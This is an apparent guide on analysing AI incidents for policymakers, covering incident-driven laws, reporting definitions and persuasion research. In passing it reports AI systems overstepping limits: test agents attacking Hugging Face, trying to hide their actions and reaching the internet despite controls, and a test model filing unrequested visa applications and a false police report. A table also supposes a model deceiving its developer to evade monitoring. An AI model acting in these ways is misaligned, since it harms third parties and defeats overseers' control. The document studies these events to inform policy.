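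A later case suggests that the line-up was the more important problem. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. As in Williams's case, they had gone straight from a facial recognition match to a photo line-up. The 2019 policy allowed the search because carjacking is a violent crime. Limiting searches by type of crime would therefore have prevented Williams's arrest but not Woodruff's. A rule against going straight from a match to a line-up might have prevented both.

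Williams sued the city in 2021, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union and others. In the settlement of June 2024, Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and accepted several restrictions:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they put a matched photo in a line-up.
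- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The police must audit their cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Part of the change began before the agreement, when the police chief announced restrictions on line-ups in August 2023, after Woodruff sued.

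There seems to be no published evaluation of the settlement's effect, and counting further wrongful arrests would be a poor way to measure it. Detroit had three publicly known cases in the five years before the settlement, or 0.6 a year. If that rate had not changed, two years without a new case would happen about 30% of the time, and four years about 9%. Some wrongful arrests also never become public. Case files would be better evidence because they could show how often officers had independent evidence before a line-up, and how many more crimes the police might have solved without the settlement.

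The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without other evidence connecting them to the crime.

### How incidents lead to laws

Williams changed one city's rules through a lawsuit. Changing a national or state law usually requires legislators' attention, which focusing events can attract.

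In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished the recognition of problems, the development of possible solutions, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. These develop largely separately, and major policy change becomes likely when they come together during a short "policy window". A disaster can open the window by making a problem obvious, but Kingdon argued that it rarely does so alone. People who already favour a solution usually have to present it as a response to the event.

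In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition of a focusing event by requiring that it also be fairly rare, affect a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their influence depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

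A writer can wrongly conclude that an incident caused a law because the law came afterwards, even if its sponsors had written most of it before the incident. Comparing dated drafts of the law with the incident's timeline helps to catch this error. The incident cannot have caused a provision that was already in a draft, though it may have helped the provision pass. A provision that first appears after the incident may be a response to it, especially if the sponsors say so.

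### Companion chatbots and SB 243

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The public learned of this mainly in October, when his mother sued the company. The lawsuit therefore fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the death does.

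State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in California three months after the lawsuit and cited Setzer's death in support of it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August, after the state senate had passed the bill. Raine's death may have added pressure in the weeks before the final vote in September, but it cannot have prompted the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October.

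Despite that pressure, legislators weakened parts of the bill during its passage, removing a ban on reward techniques that encourage heavy use and a requirement for independent audits. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support. Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots on the day he signed SB 243.

The law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

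The referral duty does badly on the counterfactual test in Raine's case. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, while his family alleges that it also encouraged his plans. If OpenAI's figure is right, a company could obey the referral duty without preventing such a death. The duty to prevent harmful content fits the family's allegation better, but the law lets companies decide much of the protocol. The evidence on causes is also limited. Character.AI agreed to settle with Setzer's mother in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether its chatbot caused his death.

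From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The law does not require them to report how many people used the chatbot or how many conversations took place, so the required figures will not be enough to calculate a referral rate.

### The Hugging Face attack and two bills

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on advanced AI on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. One bill's content had much less to do with the attack than the other's.

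The FRONTIER Act came from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, five weeks before the attack. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) shows that the draft already contained the main safety provisions. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo independent audits twice a year and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

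*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the authors later split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The attack therefore did not produce the FRONTIER Act's audits or reporting duty, though it may have helped them get attention. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) notes that Obernolte had pushed for AI regulation for years without success, and suggests that recent incidents had given him an opportunity.

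The AI Kill Switch Act is more closely connected to the attack. Buie-Moltz reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that the bill's sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, explicitly cited the incident. But two days is a short time to write a bill with detailed thresholds and penalties, so some of the work probably began earlier.

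There had also been an earlier dispute about the government's power over released models. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. The attack may have affected the Kill Switch Act's timing and the case for it more than its central idea.

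Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Companies without the required capability would risk fines of up to $2 million a day, and those that defied an order up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

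The bill might not apply to a repeat of the attack that its sponsors cite. It covers systems that companies offer to others, but most of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased model. The attack also began in a structured test, and a reportable incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

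Even without those exclusions, a shutdown order would probably have come too late, because OpenAI did not start the investigation that identified its own agents until days after the attack ended. A duty to maintain a kill switch would have required only the ability to stop the test, which OpenAI already had. Its staff had let the test continue after a warning in June, so the main gap was in the rules for deciding when to stop.

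The FRONTIER Act's measures are better suited to closing that gap. An auditor might have noticed that the people responding to alerts did not share what they knew, and a reporting duty could have brought in outsiders before the attack. But the audit would have had to cover internal tests, and the law would have had to count the early warnings as incidents.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither bill. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. After that, the sponsors would have to reintroduce any unpassed bill.

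The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan is rewriting it. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, she released an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a *Politico* report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

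The new version would also expand incident reporting. This change came after the summer's incidents, so they are more likely to have influenced it than to have influenced anything in the June draft. But the Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in November, which changed what Trahan could hope to pass, and the dates alone are not enough to tell whether the incidents or the election led to the change.

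### The White House instruction of October 2026

While Congress debated, the White House told AI companies to report incidents. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. The model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing, according to the Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* from RMF24.

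RMF24 quotes the statement as saying that notifying those affected and repairing the damage is "not optional" and a critical national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* gives a similar account. Both cite Axios, which had received the statement, so neither independently confirms it. Both note that the statement named no penalties, and UA.News adds that it included no way to check compliance.

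Clayton's remarks a week later make it doubtful that the statement created a legal duty. On October 17, he cited the visa applications as an example of why the group was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group has 120 days from its creation, until the start of February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. Until the government adopts a rule with a legal basis, a case study should describe the October statement as an instruction without known penalties. One of the four gaps, the lack of a binding federal rule, remained.

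### Which incidents a definition brings to light

A reporting law influences which case studies people can write later, because nobody has to report an event that falls outside its definition. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only after harm has happened. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and 15 days otherwise.

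The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This probably delays most reports under Article 73, so the first ones may be some time away.

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report some deception by frontier models to the state within 15 days, even if no one has been hurt. Deception in evaluations designed to elicit it is exempt. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's law set the threshold for incidents at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under that version, the first report about a dangerous model might have come after a disaster.

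A federal guidance document of October 16, 2026 takes a third approach, defining a "control incident" as one in which AI agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Companies would voluntarily share such incidents and near misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The table gives one reading of how the three definitions apply to particular events.

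| Event | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's system misranks a patient, who suffers lasting heart damage | Report required, since the Act treats emergency triage as high-risk | No | No |
| A frontier model in public use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | No | Report required if catastrophic risk materially increases | Voluntary report |
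| Agents in a test attack Hugging Face | Probably not | Arguable | Voluntary report |
| A test model submits visa applications that nobody asked for | No | Probably not | Voluntary report, if the actions count as significant |

Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as an incident under California law is arguable. ExploitGym was a test of hacking, and OpenAI had not designed it to make agents deceive the company, so the exception for evaluations may not cover the agents' attempts to hide what they did. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that deception was a predictable part of a hacking test, or that catastrophic risk did not materially increase.

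Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the EU's draft guidance for overlooking harm that builds up over many events. They also object that it gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services that gives this second objection some support. In that study, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors found the rest. A law that relies on companies' automated monitoring would miss many of the failures that people notice.

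### What other industries have learned about reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* looks for lessons in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, medicine and nuclear power. It finds that reporting systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because the two goals call for different designs. People report their own mistakes more readily if nobody will punish them, but holding a company responsible requires knowing its name and having the power to penalize it, so a government that wants both learning and accountability may need two systems.

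Aviation's voluntary reporting system is the best-known example of learning from incidents. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

US railways copied this model with much less success. NASA ran their system too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. AI developers might behave more like the railways, because they compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. General-purpose AI also causes harm in many industries, so no single regulator has the close relationship with companies that the aviation regulator has with airlines.

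Near misses are a major reason to accept voluntary reports. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that collects only serious injuries would miss most of the events the hospitals could have learned from. But near misses are most useful when they share a mechanism with the harm people want to prevent, which the slips and falls at Texas City did not. Report forms should therefore cover what nearly happened, what stopped the harm, and whether the same safeguard would work again.

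Mandatory reporting makes sense for severe harm. One study found that requiring US companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, perhaps because the threat of exposure made companies more careful. However, some state laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

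Car manufacturers exploited vague wording in a similar way. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, some denied that a problem was related to safety, and one later recalled cars for that same problem. A drafter who exempts "structured testing" from an AI reporting duty should expect companies to apply that label to as much of their work as possible.

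Someone harmed by an AI product will probably complain first to the company that runs the app, which may use another company's model. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Unless the app's operator has to pass on serious complaints, the model's developer and regulators might not hear of them.

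### How quickly to act

The main argument for legislating soon after an incident is that attention fades and the harm may continue. Delay can also make oversight harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, argues in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that AI systems become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. A government that waits for a full explanation of each incident may always be regulating the previous generation of models.

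Acting early is risky because the first account of an incident is often incomplete or wrong. In July 2026, the warnings that OpenAI had missed before the Hugging Face attack were not yet public, so legislators who introduced bills that month could not have known how much OpenAI's internal response mattered. A law based on the first account can fail to fix the actual problem while leading people to believe it has been fixed.

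Companies could also conceal weaknesses if reporting one automatically led to penalties or a shutdown, according to Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia whom Buie-Moltz interviewed. His colleague Chris Parker compares AI incidents to product recalls, in which the company often discovers the defect before outsiders can. He recommends incentives to disclose and correct problems, along with credible consequences for companies that fail to act.

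Others want heavier penalties. In ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, South African technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck says the only workable guardrails are those that carry serious consequences, such as prison. Developers may already face some consequences under existing law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, and says developers can be held legally accountable for cyberattacks that occur during testing.

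These positions are easier to reconcile if the law treats reporting and harm separately. It could penalise a company for failing to report a serious incident, protect prompt reports of near misses from punishment, and leave victims free to sue over damage. Companies would still have an incentive to hide serious harm, since a report could lead to a lawsuit. But if a hidden incident were discovered, the company would face a penalty as well as the lawsuit. The penalty would have to be large enough, and discovery likely enough, to outweigh the benefit of staying silent.

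Acting quickly is also less risky with some instruments than with others. A reporting duty produces useful information even if legislators have misunderstood the incident, and they can narrow it later if regulators receive too many trivial reports. A licensing system or a broad ban is harder to undo and does more harm if the diagnosis was wrong. After a single incident, a legislature could therefore require reports at once, set a date to review the requirement, and wait for more cases before choosing stricter measures. This approach would be too slow if the next incident could be catastrophic, which is the best argument for having some emergency powers in advance.

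Before recommending a bill, the writer can check its wording against the incident that prompted it, a different incident and a harmless event. The Kill Switch Act may fail the first check, because its exemption for structured testing seems to exclude the attack on Hugging Face. If the exemption were removed, developers might have to report every test in which a model did something dangerous under safe conditions. A narrower exemption, limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, would bring the attack under the Act and still exempt ordinary testing.

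## Writing the case for policymakers

The most direct evidence on what makes legislators open material about AI comes from a field experiment by Schiff and Schiff (2023), described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only a description of the think tank. Each type of email came in two versions, one stressing economic and geopolitical competition and the other ethics and social effects.

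Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a story and 128 with expert information. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information.

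A click does not show that anyone read the story, understood it or voted differently because of it, and it may have come from a policymaker's assistant. Some of the stories were about competition between the United States and China, so the 34% is not a figure for incidents alone. Experiments can get closer to real decisions. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern US state on real bills. He randomly varied the information they received and observed how it changed their positions. Nobody seems to have done this with AI incidents.

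The setting has also changed since 2021. At the time, offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, probably because the subject was new to them. Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) that by March 2026 state legislators were introducing thousands of AI bills, and some Democrats were comparing notes on bills and lobbyists in a private chat. An email about a wrongful arrest may now stand out less to legislators. AI may also be becoming partisan, a question Schiff later examined by surveying 129 state legislators.

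### Stories, statistics and memory

Researchers have compared the persuasiveness of stories and statistics for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. Allen and Preiss (1997) combined 15 studies and found statistics more persuasive, but the correlation was only 0.101, so the type of evidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were.

Later work suggests that whether stories or statistics persuade more depends on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), another meta-analysis, found that stories raised both perceived risk and intention to act. *The persuasive effects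 of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 systematic reviews and still found mixed evidence on stories versus statistics.

These results only partly apply to a brief. Health and environmental messages are often meant to change people's own habits, whereas a brief on the misranked heart-attack patient is meant to persuade an official to regulate someone else. Raising the official's perception of the risk is also an improvement only if they had been underestimating it.

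What policymakers remember may matter more than their first impression, since months can pass between a briefing and a vote. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) asked people to guess whether a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. For one product, participants read a story about a single reviewer, such as a man served stale sushi by a rude waiter. For another, they read a statistic, such as 4 of 13 reviews being positive. They guessed again a day later without new information, so any change in their guesses had to come from memory.

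Statistics moved people's estimates more at first, but their effect shrank by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for stories. Suppose a statistic initially moves a reader's estimate by 20 percentage points and a story moves it by 12. A day later, the statistic's effect is down to about 5 points and the story's to about 8, so the story has more influence even though it is weaker evidence.

In their 2022 working paper, Graeber and colleagues trace most of this gap to complete forgetting. Participants failed to recall the information in 73% of cases when it was a statistic and 39% when it was a story. Numbers are easily confused with other numbers, and the gap grew when people had more products to remember. Statistics faded more slowly when participants were asked to imagine a typical review alongside them.

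A writer can make a statistic easier to picture and remember by attaching it to a scene. For example, "four long waits per 1,000 heart-attack patients" can become "in a hospital that treats ten heart attacks a week, about two patients a year wait for hours," which gives the same rate.

The experiment also suggests that readers will probably remember the patient long after they forget the caveat that nobody knows how often such errors happen. Where possible, the writer should therefore make the uncertainty part of the story, for example by describing how the hospital looked for earlier misrankings and found that it had kept no records. However, the experiment used product reviews, which are very different from legislation, and none of its participants were policymakers with staff and files to consult.

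### When stories put legislators off

Two experiments with US state legislators show that a story can provoke resistance. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) asked 496 legislators to read about food deserts, poor areas without a supermarket nearby. Some read about one person and others about a community. Some also saw a national map of food deserts.

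Without the map, the story about one person produced more counterarguments and fewer thoughts in line with its message. One legislator responded, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." Adding the map offset this disadvantage. The map made no difference to the community story, which already presented the problem as larger than one person.

By the same logic, readers can dismiss a brief about only the heart-attack patient by saying that he was unlucky or that his nurse was careless. Unlike the food deserts, most AI harms haven't been counted. The writer can at least say how many hospitals use the same system, as long as she makes clear that this is how many could have the problem, not how many do.

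*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that legislators who read a story about a policy problem said they were less likely to act on it. In late 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 623 state legislators to read a story about a couple who could not afford childcare, a plain argument for public funding, both, or nothing. They then asked how likely the legislators were to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or request a staff brief. On a seven-point scale, those who read only the story scored 0.36 points lower than those who read nothing, although the same messages had increased support among the general public.

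This backfire may be due to chance. If the story had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 4% of the time, and testing several outcomes made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference. Support for the policies themselves did not change significantly. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators had already debated childcare, often along party lines, and may read advocates' stories sceptically because they use stories themselves.

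The childcare result is compatible with Schiff and Schiff's, because a story can get an office to click a link without persuading the legislator to act. It also gives writers a reason to be more careful with stories as AI becomes a familiar and contested subject.

### What officials look for in evidence

Many of the people who decide whether to buy or restrict an AI system are local officials. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment with 1,713 people working in US local government. Participants compared pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice and employee wellbeing. The programme descriptions varied randomly on 15 pieces of information, such as cost, results and evaluation method.

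| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 points |
| Sample of 5,000 people instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 points, not statistically significant |

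Participants also rated programmes with large effects as better supported by evidence, even when the evaluation method was the same. A writer therefore can't rely on readers to discount a result that rests on weak evidence. If a vendor's own test suggests that a new warning would prevent half of all misrankings, the writer should give the result and say who ran the test in the same sentence.

Participants were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a difference in percentage points. If a hospital cuts its long waits from 4 to 2 per 1,000 patients, "a 50% reduction" and "a reduction of 0.2 percentage points" are both correct. Giving the original numbers shows the reader both how much the measure helps and how rare the problem is.

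Spohn and colleagues also examined nearly 16,000 research documents and found that they rarely reported costs, political context or replications, which officials value. Briefs could usefully include these, but the study's participants were a narrow sample. Only 0.7% of the people contacted took part, and of those, 71.5% leaned Democratic and 2.5% held elected office. The experiment also measured which programmes people said they would recommend, and none of the programmes concerned AI.

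### When a vivid case misleads

A memorable case can lead readers to support a measure much broader than the problem. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) divided 1,985 Americans into four groups in June 2024. Three groups read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters, to contact voters or to do internal work, respectively, and the control group read nothing. Among those who read about deception, 38% supported an immediate pause in the development and use of powerful AI systems, compared with 29% of the control group.

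In a further experiment, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents either read about deceptive AI use by one of the two parties or read nothing. Reading about it did not lower people's ratings of the party responsible, but it did make Democrats more supportive of halting AI. Both results held whichever party had deceived voters.

Jungherr and colleagues worry that parties can use AI deceptively with little political penalty while the public turns against the technology as a whole. A rule about fake campaign material would fit that problem better than a halt to all powerful AI. Still, the rise in support for a halt doesn't prove that readers reasoned badly. Someone who learns of a harm for the first time may sensibly become more cautious, and Jungherr and colleagues call a preference for safety rational in light of perceived threats. Their study used short written descriptions, so it may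 understate the effect of repeated or emotional coverage.

Whether a detail informs or distorts depends on the conclusion it supports. The fact that the nurses had stopped questioning the system's rankings is vivid, and it also helps to explain the injury and choose a remedy. If the patient had been due to walk his daughter down the aisle the following week, that would show readers something of what he lost, but not why the system failed or whether it will fail again. A writer can delete such a detail and check whether her recommendation still follows from the rest. If the recommendation seems weaker, she was using the detail in place of evidence.

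She can also imagine the case an opponent would choose. The vendor could describe a woman who survived because the system spotted a heart attack that a tired nurse had missed. The woman's story would be as moving as the man's, but neither shows how many patients the system helps or harms. If the opposing story would change a legislator's mind, the brief needs to compare error rates with and without the system, or should say plainly that nobody has made that comparison.

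Vivid details are a legitimate way to show how severe a harm is. A legislator who learns that Williams spent about 30 hours in custody understands the harm better than one who reads only the abstract term "wrongful arrest." But a good description of severity can also make the event seem common.

### The format of a brief

A brief for policymakers can fit on one page, with the full incident analysis available separately. It needs six parts:

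- Event: what happened, when, who suffered what harm, and which organisation ran the system.
- Causes: the contributing factors somebody could change, and any part of the explanation that is still missing.
- Risk type: one plain label, with a note if the case is only a precursor or an analogy.
- How common it is: a rate, a count with its source, or "unknown".
- Candidate interventions: two or three measures, with who would carry them out, what they would cost and what existing process they could use.
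- What the case does not show: the wrong conclusion a reader is most likely to draw.

Information on how often such incidents happen should come soon after the description of the event, because the legislators who read only one person's story were quick to argue with it. The format includes costs and existing processes because officials say they use that information. A writer who wants to stay neutral can cover the political context by reporting who has the authority to act and whether a bill is already under discussion, without advising anyone on how to win a vote. Apparently, no experiment has tested the whole format on an AI incident.

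A brief must also reach the right person. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials of emailed fact sheets. Engagement increased most often when recipients were chosen by their committee and when the subject line included the legislator's name or district. How common the problem was in the legislator's state mostly made no difference to engagement, but a committee deciding what to do will still need that figure.

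### Specimen: Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a convenient example because it is short and public, and its findings come from a neutral body, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The left column contains a complete brief of about 250 words, and the right column explains each line.

| Brief | Why it is written this way |
|---|---|
| **Tribunal holds airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer** | The title gives the outcome and does not generalise to all chatbots. |
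| In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying his ticket. The airline later refused, because its policy excluded claims made after travel. | The death stays in because it is the reason he asked about this fare. His name is public, but the reader doesn't need it here. |
| In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812, including C$651 in damages. | The sum shows that the harm was small. The separate figure for damages keeps interest and fees from inflating it. |
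| Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal found that the airline had still not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. | The airline's defence comes before the finding. "Argued" and "found" separate a party's claim from a ruling. |
| The cause of the wrong answer is unknown, because the airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. | The gap is part of the story, so readers may remember it. |
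| Risk type: false or misleading information. | The label describes the harm and does not guess at a technical fault. |
| How common: unknown. The decision concerns one customer and does not say how many others received the same answer. | One case provides no rate, and the brief says so directly. |
| Option 1: companies compare chatbot answers with their published policies after every change to either. This costs staff time. | This check would probably have caught the error, because the answer contradicted the airline's own page. |
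| Option 2: consumer agencies record chatbot complaints separately. This costs little if they already sort complaints, but misses customers who never complain. | The measure uses an existing process and addresses the missing count. Its weakness appears beside its cost. |
| A new liability law may be unnecessary, because the tribunal applied existing law on negligent misrepresentation. | A policymaker needs to know when the law already covers an event. |
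| The case does not show that chatbots make more mistakes than human staff. The decision does not bind other courts. | These are the two conclusions readers are most likely to draw too quickly. |
| Source: the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). | Readers can check every factual statement about the event against one public document. |

The brief does not call the error a "hallucination", the term for a language model's invented answers. The customer used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the decision does not specify what kind of software it was. An employee may have written the wrong answer in advance. If so, the event hardly counts as an AI incident, and testing a language model would be the wrong remedy. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the published policy would catch either kind of error, so it is a safer recommendation.

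The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This well-known line is the tribunal's description of the airline's argument, so a brief should not present it as a quotation from the company. Air Canada had argued, unsuccessfully, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

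### Fairness to the people involved

Someone harmed in an incident may not want to become a permanent example. The writer should ask before naming a victim or using details from their private life, explain who will read the brief, and accept a refusal. Removing the name is sometimes not enough to hide the victim's identity. In a small town, neighbours could recognise a patient from the date, the hospital and "a man with a heart attack", so the writer might give only the month and the region.

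In many places it is lawful to name someone who appears in a public court record, but it isn't always necessary. Williams's name is hard to avoid because his lawsuit changed police rules. A brief on the Tempe crash, however, can call the employee involved "the operator" without losing anything.

Companies deserve a chance to correct errors. The writer can send the company the factual passages with a deadline, then report its answer or say that it didn't reply. She should not let the company approve her conclusions. If she cannot verify an accusation and her argument doesn't need it, she should leave it out, because including it would be unfair and could lead to a defamation claim if it is false.

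The writer also has a duty to disclose who paid for the work. Axios reports that political groups favouring lighter AI regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want stricter rules. A legislator will reasonably want to know whether a moving story comes from an injured person's lawyer, a rival company or an independent researcher.

### Disputed facts and corrections

A case study should use different verbs for allegations, admissions and findings. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide plans, and OpenAI says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help. Both statements could be true. A settlement, such as Character.AI's with Sewell Setzer's mother, should not be described as a finding.

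When people dispute a fact, the writer should check whether her recommendation depends on it. For example, people disagree about why agents attacked Hugging Face. A brief that recommends keeping test answers off the internet should give both accounts, because its recommendation depends on which is right. The disagreement matters much less to a brief that recommends clearer rules for stopping a test.

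If an important fact turns out to be wrong, the writer should send the correction to everyone who received the brief, because changing the web page alone won't reach them. Even then, the original story may still influence readers. Evidence Investor, an investment website, reports a newer study by Graeber's research group in which emotionally charged stories continued to affect people after a correction, while neutral ones did not. This is a second-hand account of an experiment about invented companies, but it supports describing events neutrally from the start, which takes little effort and leaves less to undo if a fact proves wrong.

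### Details that could help imitators

Some incidents are easy to copy, so an account of a fraud or a cyberattack can leave out the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps. A policymaker only needs to know what kind of weakness the attacker used, what access it gave and which measure would fix the weakness. In the Arup case, "criminals impersonated colleagues on a video call" is enough to explain why a second person should approve large payments.

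The same applies when AI agents get around their developers' restrictions. A brief can say that agents reached the internet despite controls meant to prevent it, without explaining how. If the weakness hasn't been fixed, even a general description may help an attacker, so the writer should tell the affected organisation first and agree on a reasonable publication date.

Outsiders cannot check a claim when its evidence is secret, and a company could use "security" as an excuse to hide its mistakes. One compromise is to publish the general account and give the technical details to a regulator or to investigators who can confirm them. The public brief should then name who checked the restricted material and describe the kind of information it omits.

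Cases involving suicide need particular care. The World Health Organization advises journalists to avoid describing the method, attributing suicide to a single cause or sensationalizing the story. It also advises them to tell readers where to get help. A brief on a companion chatbot can explain how the system responded to a user in distress without reproducing harmful passages from the conversation. A legislator who needs those passages to judge a bill can ask for the court record.

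## Using cases in teaching and research, and checking their effect

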